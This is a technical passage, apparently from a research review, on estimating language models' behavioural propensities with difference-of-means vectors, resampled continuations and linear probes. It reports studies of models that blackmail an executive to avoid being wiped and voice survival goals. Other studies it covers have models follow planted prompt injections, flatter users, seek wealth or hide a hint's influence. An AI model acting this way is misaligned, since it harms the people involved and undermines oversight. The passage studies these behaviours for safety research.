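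The difference between the group means is smaller than the distance of 1 between the two activations because each group contains both prompts. This shortens the vector without changing its direction, so a vector built from sampled outcomes and one built from extreme examples can't use the same scale.

One response per prompt is therefore enough to estimate the right covariance, although each label is noisy. For a fixed number of responses, using many prompts once each is better than using a few repeatedly, provided new prompts are easy to find. A second response to an old prompt reduces only the noise in that prompt's label, while a response to a new prompt also reduces the error from having a limited selection of prompts.

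Labelling a prompt by whether *any* of several responses shows the behaviour can obscure differences in propensity. With six responses, a prompt with propensity 0.3 gets a positive label 88% of the time and one with propensity 0.7 gets it 99.9% of the time, so the contrast hardly distinguishes them. Sadeghi and Becker used this kind of label for a different purpose, putting 4,000 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, to their three models and recording whether any of six answers was correct. They acknowledge that the labels are biased, since five samples will all miss a correct answer 44% of the time if it has a 15% chance of appearing in each.

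That experiment is closer to measuring propensity than their tests on finished texts, because the activation came from the last prompt token, before any answer. They fitted a corrected direction to the labels and tested it on questions for which the model's temperature-0 answer was wrong or an abstention. In all three models, the direction was a better predictor of whether any sampled answer would be correct than the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities. The activations therefore contained information about later answers that this entropy did not capture.

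### What the covariance identity guarantees

The identity leads to a modest guarantee for the plain score. Over the prompts used to build the vector, the covariance between the projection $v\cdot a$ and the propensity is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v\cdot a,\,p) = v\cdot\operatorname{Cov}(a,p) = \bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

This is positive unless $v$ is zero, so with enough examples, a score built from sampled outcomes must rise with propensity on average. The relationship can still be very weak, because activations may vary a lot along $v$ for other reasons. It is also not guaranteed for a different set of prompts, where activation and propensity may vary together differently.

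Of all vectors of a given length, the plain vector $v$ gives the projection with the largest covariance with propensity. Linear regression of propensity on the activation gives the projection with the largest correlation. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(a,p)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations together. Sadeghi and Becker show algebraically that multiplying the linear discriminant by $\Sigma$ gives a multiple of $v$, so regression leads to the same direction as the Gaussian argument, $S^{-1}v$, even if the Gaussian assumption is false. In that case, though, this direction is only the best linear predictor, and the true log-odds may not be linear in the activation.

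According to a theorem in EleutherAI's post on difference-in-means, if a linear predictor of a yes-or-no label does better than a constant guess, its weights must be at less than 90 degrees to the difference of means, $v$. This holds for nearly all the usual measures of prediction error. The limit is loose, since half of all directions satisfy it, including many that are almost perpendicular to $v$.

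Outcome labels also change what counts as a good ROC area. In the two-prompt example, activation and propensity match perfectly, but the second prompt produces 30% of the responses without the behaviour. If ties count as half, the ROC area is 0.70. No score based on the prompt could reach a higher area, because the rest of the variation comes from sampling. A low area may therefore mean that the prompts have middling propensities, and we cannot tell from the area alone whether this or a poor score is the cause.

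When every example comes from one prompt, the propensity at the last prompt token is constant, so the covariance and the contrast are both zero there. The propensity does vary at later tokens. Suppose a model writes 100 partial responses to one prompt, each five sentences long, and the experimenter samples one continuation from each. Each partial response is a prefix with its own activation and propensity, so the identity still applies. The prompt's topic is the same for every prefix and cannot contribute to the vector. But some prefixes may already contain a refusal, which puts their propensity near 1. The covariance is then largely a contrast between texts with and without a refusal, which makes the vector a detection feature. Removing those prefixes leaves a contrast between prefixes that contain no refusal but differ in how likely one is to follow.

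### Evidence from adding the vector

The theory so far describes what an outside observer can calculate from activations. We would have more reason to trust a projection on unfamiliar prompts if the model itself stored its inclination as a position along a line and converted that position into log-odds in a regular way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers the most precise evidence for this.

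Bigelow and colleagues used personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist in their experiments. The model answered yes or no to whether a statement was something it would say. They pushed the model towards the persona by including up to 128 example answers that fit the persona in the prompt, and by adding a multiple of a difference-of-means vector to the activations. They took the probability of the answer that matched the persona directly from the logits of "Yes" and "No".

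They treat the model as a reasoner that weighs the persona against its absence. In their account the examples act as evidence, and steering changes how plausible the persona was to begin with. With $N$ examples and $t$ times the vector added, their formula is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + k\,t + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the starting log-odds, and $k$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term lets each further example have a smaller effect than the one before. Steering by a given amount therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.05 to 0.13 and one of 0.50 to 0.73.

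Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants for each persona and tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fitting. Across five personas, the average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 or 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B.

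These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but many S-shaped curves would correlate well with such data, because the examples and the steering together moved the probabilities over most of the range from 0 to 1. The fits also used averages over many questions, so they don't show that individual prompts follow the formula. The formula held only for moderate steering, and beyond a strength that differed between personas, the answers drifted towards chance, whatever the number of examples.

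The larger gap is that the experiments tested adding the vector, whereas measuring propensity means reading how much of it is already present in an activation. Bigelow and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the log-odds of a concept rise in proportion to the amount of its direction present. Under that assumption, projection would work almost perfectly. But they tested only what the assumption implies for steering, and a weaker assumption implies the same thing.

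Suppose the log-odds are $w\cdot a + c$, for any weights $w$. Adding $t$ times $v$ changes them by $t\,(w\cdot v)$, which is the same for every activation. This constant change matches the steering results even if $w$ and $v$ point in quite different directions. In the example with unequal noise, adding the vector (1, 1) raises the log-odds by 4.25 for every activation, although projecting onto (1, 1) put two prompts in the wrong order.

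Sadeghi and Becker found the same split between reading and steering in practice. For truthfulness, the direction that was best for reading moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the plain difference of means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. Another of EleutherAI's theorems may help to explain why the plain difference steers well. When the weights the model uses are unknown, moving along the difference of means guarantees the largest worst-case change in the model's internal prediction. This makes it a safe choice for steering, but the theorem doesn't cover how much unrelated variation a projection would pick up.

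The difference between reading and adding also appears in the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses. In the best-known formal version, published by Kiho Park and colleagues in 2024, each concept has one direction among the final activations, for adding, and another among the unembedding vectors, which convert activations into logits, for reading. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates that multiplying the first direction by the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors gives the second, up to scale. So even if every concept is a straight line, getting from the vector one adds to the vector one reads with requires a correction, though a different one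 from $S^{-1}$.

### Beliefs on curved surfaces

Some of what a model infers may not lie along a straight line in its activations. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that curve, so the researchers knew what the model expected at each point. They then varied the curve's mean from 300 to 700 and compared the activations.

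The activations formed a smooth but clearly curved path. Linear probes still separated the means with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. However, the direction found by a probe fitted to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 became steadily worse at separating neighbouring means further along the path.

The difference of means between the two ends of the curve is a straight line that cuts across it. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway along that line, the model's predictions centred near 500 but were much too spread out. Moving the activations off the curve had also changed the model's belief about the spread, which the experimenters meant to leave unchanged.

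When a projection is used for reading, the error depends on how strongly the path bends. If a belief changes at a steady rate along a semicircular path, the first quarter of the path covers only 15% of the straight line between its ends. A projection onto that line would understate changes near both ends and exaggerate those in the middle, but it would still rank all the points correctly. If the path continued beyond a semicircle, part of it would double back and the projection would put some points in the wrong order.

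It is unclear how far this applies to propensities. A belief about a mean takes many values, and Sarfati and colleagues caution that their evidence comes only from numerical settings. The choice between refusing and complying may be simpler, and the persona results suggest that log-odds respond almost linearly to moderate steering. But a vector built from clear refusals and clear compliance fixes only the two ends of the scale. We have to measure propensities to find out whether prompts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 fall between those ends in the right order.

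## How does resampling measure a propensity, and how precisely?

Resampling estimates a propensity by running the model many times from the same prefix and counting how often the behaviour appears. A projection score must agree with these counts to qualify as a measure of propensity, but the counts also contain error.

### The procedure

To measure a propensity partway through a response, an experimenter cuts the response after some token or sentence and has the model write many continuations from that point. The resampled rate is the share of continuations that the judge counts as showing the behaviour. Repeating this at every token or sentence gives a curve of how the propensity changed as the model wrote.

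A simple identity links neighbouring points on the curve. If $x$ is the prefix and $w$ is a possible next token or sentence, then

$$p(B \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\,p(B \mid xw).$$

The current propensity is the average of the propensities after each possible next step, weighted by the probability of the step. In the copyright example, the propensity to refuse was 0.7 at the end of the prompt. If half of all first sentences raise it to 0.9, the other half must lower it to 0.5 on average. The average curve over all the responses the model might write therefore stays at 0.7, while individual curves end near 1 or 0. If an experimenter selects only responses that ended in a refusal, the curves of those responses will rise on average, whatever the text contains.

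Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this identity token by token, in a procedure they call Forking Paths Analysis. They began with a response that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated by choosing the most probable token at every step. At each position they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then weighted each token's answers by that token's probability to get the distribution of final answers at that position.

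Some of the curves changed abruptly. For one question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. For the first part of the response, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the model wrote the token "Mia", and almost all continuations from there ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues call such points forking tokens. They ran a statistical test for sudden changes on 30 responses from each of seven tasks, and found at least one change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of responses to exam questions, and none of the responses to a simple coin-flip problem. Some forks occurred at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening bracket.

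### Resampling sentence by sentence

Modern reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so later studies mostly resample at sentence boundaries. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

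In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading zero does not count. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then jumped at the thirteenth, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first.

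An older method, which takes less compute, interrupts the model's reasoning and makes it answer immediately. In this example, this method failed to detect the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model had chosen a better plan but had not yet carried it out. The propensity depends on the answer the model would give after finishing its reasoning, so a forced answer can't replace resampling.

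Across all 20 responses, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps changed the distribution of final answers more than sentences containing calculations. Bogdan and colleagues call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

### Blackmail in four reasoning models

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a harmful behaviour. In the test scenario, which other researchers designed, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair.

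The researchers used four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, one from Nvidia's Nemotron family and one from DeepSeek. For each model they collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail, then sampled 100 continuations at each sentence of the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as making a plan, finding leverage over someone or expressing a wish to survive.

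To measure the importance of a sentence, Macar and colleagues compared the outcomes that followed it with the outcomes when the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k},$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probabilities of outcome $k$ in the two cases. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, a KL divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 2 percentage points, and 0.003 to about 4.

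By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. However, a reasoning model often returns to an idea after the sentence expressing it has been replaced. The researchers searched each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two were similar enough, they resampled again from the point where the idea had come back. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it took before its idea stopped reappearing. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

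Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their recalculated importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are mostly rationalisations and do not drive the decision to blackmail.

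A change of 2 to 4 percentage points is smaller than the sampling error of a single rate from 100 continuations, so the finding depends on averaging over many sentences. Noise is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, because a KL divergence can't be negative and sampling noise tends to inflate it. A more serious limitation is that the experiment removed sentences about survival, and a model could have a propensity for self-preservation without writing any. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and acknowledge that internal representations may not match the text.

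### Inserted sentences and hidden hints

Resampling can also show how a change to the text affects a propensity. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from another model or from a different response by the same model. These insertions mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. They also had the model write many possible next sentences from the same prefix, and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail.

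This is probably because the model's own sentences fit their context. "However, that's speculative" responds to the sentence before it, whereas a generic remark about ethics is easy to ignore. The pattern was less clear for mathematics problems, where the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the following text in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for handwritten ones.

An experimenter could edit responses to create prefixes with different propensities for testing a projection score. Resampling would measure the propensity of each edited prefix correctly, but activations and propensities might be related differently in edited text than in ordinary text, so prefixes that the model wrote itself are safer.

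Another experiment traced how a hint influenced responses that never mentioned it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions for which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without referring to the hint. They then copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt *without* the hint, sampled 100 completions, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

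The share of completions with the hinted answer generally rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Some rise was inevitable because every chosen response ended in the hinted answer, but a single jump would also have reached that end point, so the selection does not explain why the rise was gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

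A propensity can change sharply at one token, as with the actress, or slowly over dozens of sentences. A fair test of a projection score must therefore compare it with a rate resampled from the token where the experimenter recorded the activation.

### Sampling error

Each continuation either shows the behaviour or does not, so a resampled rate behaves like the share of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. With a propensity of $p$ and $n$ continuations, its standard error is

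$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every evaluation result. When $n$ is large, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

| True propensity | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.158 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
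| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

If 7 of 10 continuations are refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the propensity is 0.40 to 0.89. With 70 of 100, it narrows to 0.60 to 0.78.

A change between two points on a curve is harder to measure than a single point, because both rates contain noise. Near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two rates is 0.22 with 10 samples each and 0.07 with 100. If the propensity stayed at exactly 0.5 through a response of 144 sentences, the measured rate would still change by more than 0.14 at about 7 of the 143 steps, even with 100 samples per sentence.

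In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked whether real curves follow these formulas. They used two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 exam questions, and sampled 200 continuations at every token for one model and at every sentence for the other. In theory, the differences between independent estimates shrink in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$. The measured exponent was −0.48 for both models.

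Collecting more data for two questions, up to 1,000 samples per position, smoothed the curves except at a few forks. Most of the small jumps in curves with few samples are therefore noise, probably including some of those in the 2024 study, but the large forks are real.

Because the curves are mostly smooth, an experimenter can improve the estimate at one position by using samples from neighbouring positions. The method in *Forking Fast* first looks for forks and then averages nearby rates between them. With measurements every four tokens, this made 5 samples per position about as accurate as 25, and 30 as accurate as 100. There was no gain at 100 samples, and at the largest forks smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw rates. The smoothed estimates were also less certain than their intervals implied. On the questions used to develop the method, intervals meant to contain the true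 value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time.

### How noisy labels limit a correlation

Sampling error can make a good projection score look poor. If a score correctly predicts a propensity of 0.5, only a quarter of labels computed from ten samples are exactly 0.5, and the average difference between label and prediction is 0.12. With 100 samples, the average difference is 0.04.

Noise also reduces correlations. The highest correlation that any predictor can be expected to reach with a noisy measurement is its noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives it for brain imaging as the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the measured values. For resampled rates, this is

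$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/n}},$$

where the variance and the average are over the prefixes in the test.

If propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6, as Miller calculates. The ceiling is then $\sqrt{n/(n+2)}$, or 0.91 for 10 samples. It is much lower when the propensities are close together.

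| Propensities spread evenly between | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 0 and 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the score's correlation with the true propensities. With ten samples per prefix, an observed correlation of 0.60 over the widest range of propensities becomes 0.66, while one of 0.30 over propensities between 0.4 and 0.6 becomes 0.87. The second score distinguishes its test prefixes better, although its observed correlation is half as large. When the ceiling is low, the corrected correlation is very uncertain, so collecting more samples is better than relying on the correction.

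The true variance of the propensities is usually unknown, but the experimenter can estimate the ceiling without it by splitting the samples for each prefix in half. The correlation between the halves across prefixes estimates the square of the ceiling for a half-sized sample. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* used a similar split to see how well any model could predict bias scores.

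Noisy labels do less harm in training than in testing. In training, the noise averages out over many prefixes, as it does when researchers build a vector from one response per prompt. Researchers can therefore train a probe on rough resampled rates, but testing it against rates that rough would make it look less accurate than it is.

### Rare behaviours

If a behaviour never appears in the samples, the estimated rate is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0, but the true propensity may still be above zero. If the propensity is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, which is therefore the approximate 95% upper bound. With no cases in 3,000 samples, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. The approximation is too rough for ten samples, where the exact bound is 0.26, so a prefix labelled 0 out of 10 could lead to the behaviour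 about a quarter of the time.

Ranking rare propensities takes even more data than bounding them. The relative error of a small rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of times the behaviour is observed. Measuring a propensity of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% therefore takes about 100 occurrences, or about 100,000 samples.

### What resampling costs

Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Forking Paths Analysis used about a million tokens per response, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5. The method is much more expensive for reasoning models because their responses are long. The average response in *Thought Anchors* had 4,208 tokens. If the average continuation is about half as long as the response, 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences take about 30 million tokens, or 7,000 times as many as the response itself. The main data set for *Forking Fast* took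 1.77 billion tokens.

Measuring at fewer positions reduces the number of samples needed. *Forking Fast* found that wider gaps between measurements added little error on flat stretches but could miss a fork. With 30 samples per position, the average error near forks rose from 0.07 with measurements every four tokens to 0.16 with measurements every sixteen.

To estimate the typical effect of a kind of sentence, an experimenter can instead spread the samples over many responses. Macar and colleagues did this for a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 responses and sampled one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the changes in the decision. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by an average of 7.5 percentage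 points. These averages are informative about kinds of sentences, but a single continuation gives almost no information about the propensity at any particular sentence.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times per prompt to create training labels, but they considered resampling impractical in deployment, as did Kortukov and colleagues.

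### Errors that more samples do not remove

With enough samples, the resampled rate settles on the rate at which the *judge* reports the behaviour. If the judge detects a share $h$ of true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, this rate is

$$q = hp + f(1-p).$$

If the judge detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others, a propensity of 0.5 would be measured as 0.46, which may be tolerable. A propensity of 0.001 would be measured as 0.021, and about 96% of the reported cases would be false. Taking a million samples would make the estimate very precise but would not remove this error. For a rare behaviour, it is therefore worth checking by hand every reported case and a sample of the responses that the judge did not flag.

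Differences in sampling settings can also make measured rates disagree. *Thought Anchors* used a temperature of 0.6, *Thought Branches* 0.7 and *Forking Fast* 1.0, so rates from the three studies would not be comparable even for the same prefix. *Forking Fast* also stopped one model's continuations after 400 tokens, and a limit like this would undercount a behaviour that tends to appear late.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the quantity being measured. For a yes-or-no question with a one-token answer, temperature 0 turns every propensity above 0.5 into 1 and every propensity below 0.5 into 0. If propensities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3. At temperature 0 the average becomes 3/4, and propensities between 0.5 and 1 can no longer be told apart.

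New prompts help more than repeated responses to old ones when measuring an average rate, just as they do when building a vector. In Miller's example, where propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second response to every prompt reduces the variance of the estimated average by a third, and further responses can never bring the total reduction above two-thirds. Each doubling of the number of prompts halves the variance.

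Prefixes from the same response share most of their text, so they are not independent prompts either. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by assuming the questions were independent. A curve with 144 points therefore provides much less evidence about a score than 144 unrelated prompts would. The blackmail curves in *Thought Branches* come from 80 responses by four models, but all 80 respond to the same set of emails.

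## Do difference-of-means vectors agree with resampled rates?

Studies that compare activations with resampled rates have found that activations contain information about what a model will go on to do. It is less certain whether a difference-of-means vector extracts that information. The two most relevant studies used such vectors to steer the model, but estimated probabilities from activations using probes fitted to the resampled rates.

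### Steering towards an answer, token by token

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model, to think step by step. They chose four questions from three sets of mathematics and science problems. The model gave its most common answer to each question in only four to six of ten trial responses. For each question, they took one response and used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the probability of every final answer at each token.

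Their main example is about a book that makes a 10% profit when it sells for 27.50. The book therefore cost 25.00, and selling it for 25.75 makes a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it could now calculate the loss. At the word "loss", token 114 of the response, the probability moved abruptly from the correct answer, a 3% profit, to a 3% loss.

To build a vector for an answer, Zur and colleagues generated 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that ended in a different one. They took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at a given token position. All the responses answer the same question, so the vector can only contain differences that arise after the prompt. They tried many positions and kept the one whose vector best classified new responses by their final answer. For the book question this was token 200, at layer 12, where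 the vector classified about 80% of responses correctly.

The response is almost over by token 200. Zur and colleagues point out that the final answer has probably already appeared in the text by then, and that the best positions did not coincide with the forks. The vector therefore probably detects an answer that is already written, and 80% accuracy is not especially high for that task.

The researchers then steered with this late vector. They sampled ten continuations from each token of the original response, adding the vector at that token and every later one. They defined steering success as the share of these continuations that ended in the target answer, minus the resampled rate without steering. When the target was the correct answer, steering success was fairly high up to the word "loss" and dropped almost to zero there.

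The correlation between log steering success and the target answer's log resampled probability was 0.57 across the tokens of this response and averaged 0.64 over the four questions.

### What the steering correlation can show

Steering success is $q-p$, where $p$ is the resampled rate without steering (the base rate) and $q$ is the rate with it. Success is calculated from $p$, so the two quantities in the correlation are not independent. If steering always produced the same rate, say 0.8, success would fall by exactly as much as $p$ rose, and the correlation would be negative. The correlation is positive, so steering does not always produce the same rate.

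Sampling error also tends to lower the correlation, because if resampling overestimates $p$ at some token, the calculated success there is too low by the same amount. The true correlation may therefore be higher than 0.57.

However, almost any vector that steers at all could produce a positive correlation on logarithmic axes. If steering adds a constant to the log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found in their persona experiments, then a constant of 2.2 multiplies the odds by nine.

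| Base rate $p$ | Steered rate $q$ | Steering success $q-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Steering success rises with the base rate up to 0.25 and then falls again. In the plot for the book question, though, base rates below 0.1 take up more than two-thirds of the logarithmic axis, and in that range success always rises with the base rate. (Zur and colleagues do not explain how they plotted tokens where success was zero or negative, which have no logarithm.)

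To produce this pattern, the vector only needs to raise the log-odds by a similar amount everywhere when it is added. A vector can do this even if projecting activations onto it ranks them in the wrong order, as in the earlier example with unequal noise.

Zur and colleagues take their result to show that a model is easiest to steer when it is uncertain. The table partly supports this, because success peaks at a middling base rate. But their correlation is with the probability of one answer, not with uncertainty. After the word "loss", the probability of the correct answer was close to zero and the model was almost certain to give the wrong one, so this example can't show whether steering depends on uncertainty or on the probability of the correct answer.

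A more direct test would have been to project the activation at each token onto the late vector and compare the scores with the resampled rates. Zur and colleagues had the data to do this but reported only the steering results.

### Predicting the distribution of answers

In a separate experiment, Zur and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the whole resampled distribution of final answers from the activation at a single token. The loss was the KL divergence between the resampled distribution and the prediction, averaged over ten questions from AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

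| Basis of the prediction | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's activations, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2 2B's activations for the same text, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

If two answers were equally likely, predicting 72% and 28% would give a loss of 0.11, and predicting 78% and 22% would give a loss of 0.19.

The comparison with Gemma matters because the text alone often indicates how a response will end. Anyone who reads that the model is about to calculate a loss can guess that the answer will be a loss. A probe on Llama's activations could therefore succeed just because they represent the text, without using any information specific to Llama's tendencies. Gemma processed the same text, so its activations should contain much of the same information, but less about what Llama in particular tends to do next, because Gemma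 did not produce the response.

Gemma's activations gave most of the same improvement over the simple baselines, so the text accounts for most of the predictive success. The remaining gap, between 0.19 and 0.11, is the evidence that Llama's activations contain something beyond the text. This assumes that the two models represent the text equally well, but Gemma-2 2B is smaller and its activations may be a poorer summary. Using both models' activations to predict *Gemma's* answers would help to settle this.

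The experiment also used only ten questions, and the probes' task was easy for two reasons. First, Zur and colleagues tested them on held-out tokens that apparently came from the same responses as the training tokens. Outcome curves are mostly flat between forks, so neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same resampled distribution. Second, most of the distributions probably put nearly all their probability on one answer. Predicting equal probabilities for AQuA's five options gave a loss of 1.53, close to the maximum of 1.61 that it would reach if one answer were always certain. The probes may therefore mostly have identified the answer the model was already almost certain to give. Gemma's probe had the same advantages, so they don't explain the gap between the models.

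### Six behaviours in four reasoning models

The larger study, by Kortukov and colleagues, measured behaviours closer to safety researchers' concerns. They used Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all at temperature 1.

| Name | Task | What the model does when the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Two-option question | Prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later |
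| Wealth seeking | Two-option question | Puts its own financial gain first |
| Survival instinct | Two-option question | Prefers to keep running |
| Refusal | Harmful request | *Complies* with the request |
| Prompt injection | Task with an extra instruction planted in the data | Carries out the planted instruction |
| Sycophancy | Reddit post by someone whom most readers judged to be in the wrong | Sides with the author of the post |

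The researchers sampled ten responses per prompt and ten continuations after every sentence, though an appendix gives 30 continuations per sentence for the DeepSeek model. Between 23% and 88% of prompts led to mixed outcomes. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and paired it with the rate resampled from that point. For each model and behaviour, they fitted a linear probe on 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others. Predicting the rate on new prompts is harder than predicting it at another token of the same response.

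The probes predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, and their accuracy was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. The average error in the predicted probability was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the two-option questions and usually 0.1 to 0.2 for the other tasks. Probes with a hidden layer of 1,024 units were only slightly better, so a linear probe could use most of the information that these probes could.

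The accuracies are hard to compare across behaviours because some outcomes are much more common than others. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of unsteered responses in the steering experiments, so always predicting the other option would be right for most such prompts. The errors in probability are more informative, and every probe had a clearly lower error than always predicting the average rate. Label noise also makes the probes look worse than they are. With ten continuations per prefix, a perfect probe would appear wrong 37% of the time on prefixes with a propensity of 0.6.

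Kortukov and colleagues had no equivalent of Zur and colleagues' Gemma control. Reasoning models often discuss what they are inclined to do, so a probe might learn to recognise a chain of thought that argues for compliance. Such a probe would still be a useful predictor, but someone reading the text might predict the behaviour equally well.

### Detection features and prediction features

Kortukov and colleagues tested whether a detector of past behaviour can also predict future behaviour. They fitted a second set of linear probes, using activations from the final answers only. By then the model has usually shown or avoided the behaviour, so these probes learn to detect something already in the text. The researchers then applied both sets of probes to every part of the responses.

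For all six behaviours, the probes fitted to final answers were considerably worse at predicting the outcome from the chain of thought. The difference shrank towards the last third of the reasoning and almost disappeared in the final answers. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently, with separate detection and prediction features.

This result is a reason for caution about difference-of-means vectors, because researchers usually build them from finished responses. But the comparison involved two kinds of fitted probe, and neither was a raw projection onto a difference of means. Kortukov and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors from all the tokens of the final answers, but used them only for steering.

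Their conclusion about separate features is also stronger than the measurements justify. Average error and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 both depend on the probe's zero point. Activations in a chain of thought differ from those in an answer in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. If these differences shifted every chain-of-thought activation towards one side of the threshold, accuracy would be poor even for a probe that ranked the prefixes perfectly.

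A probe fitted to final answers may also give predictions that are too extreme, because the outcome is normally settled by then and the training data include few uncertain cases. Neither problem would affect a rank correlation between predicted and resampled rates. These detection probes give poor probabilities early in the reasoning, but until someone reports a rank correlation, we won't know how well they order the prefixes.

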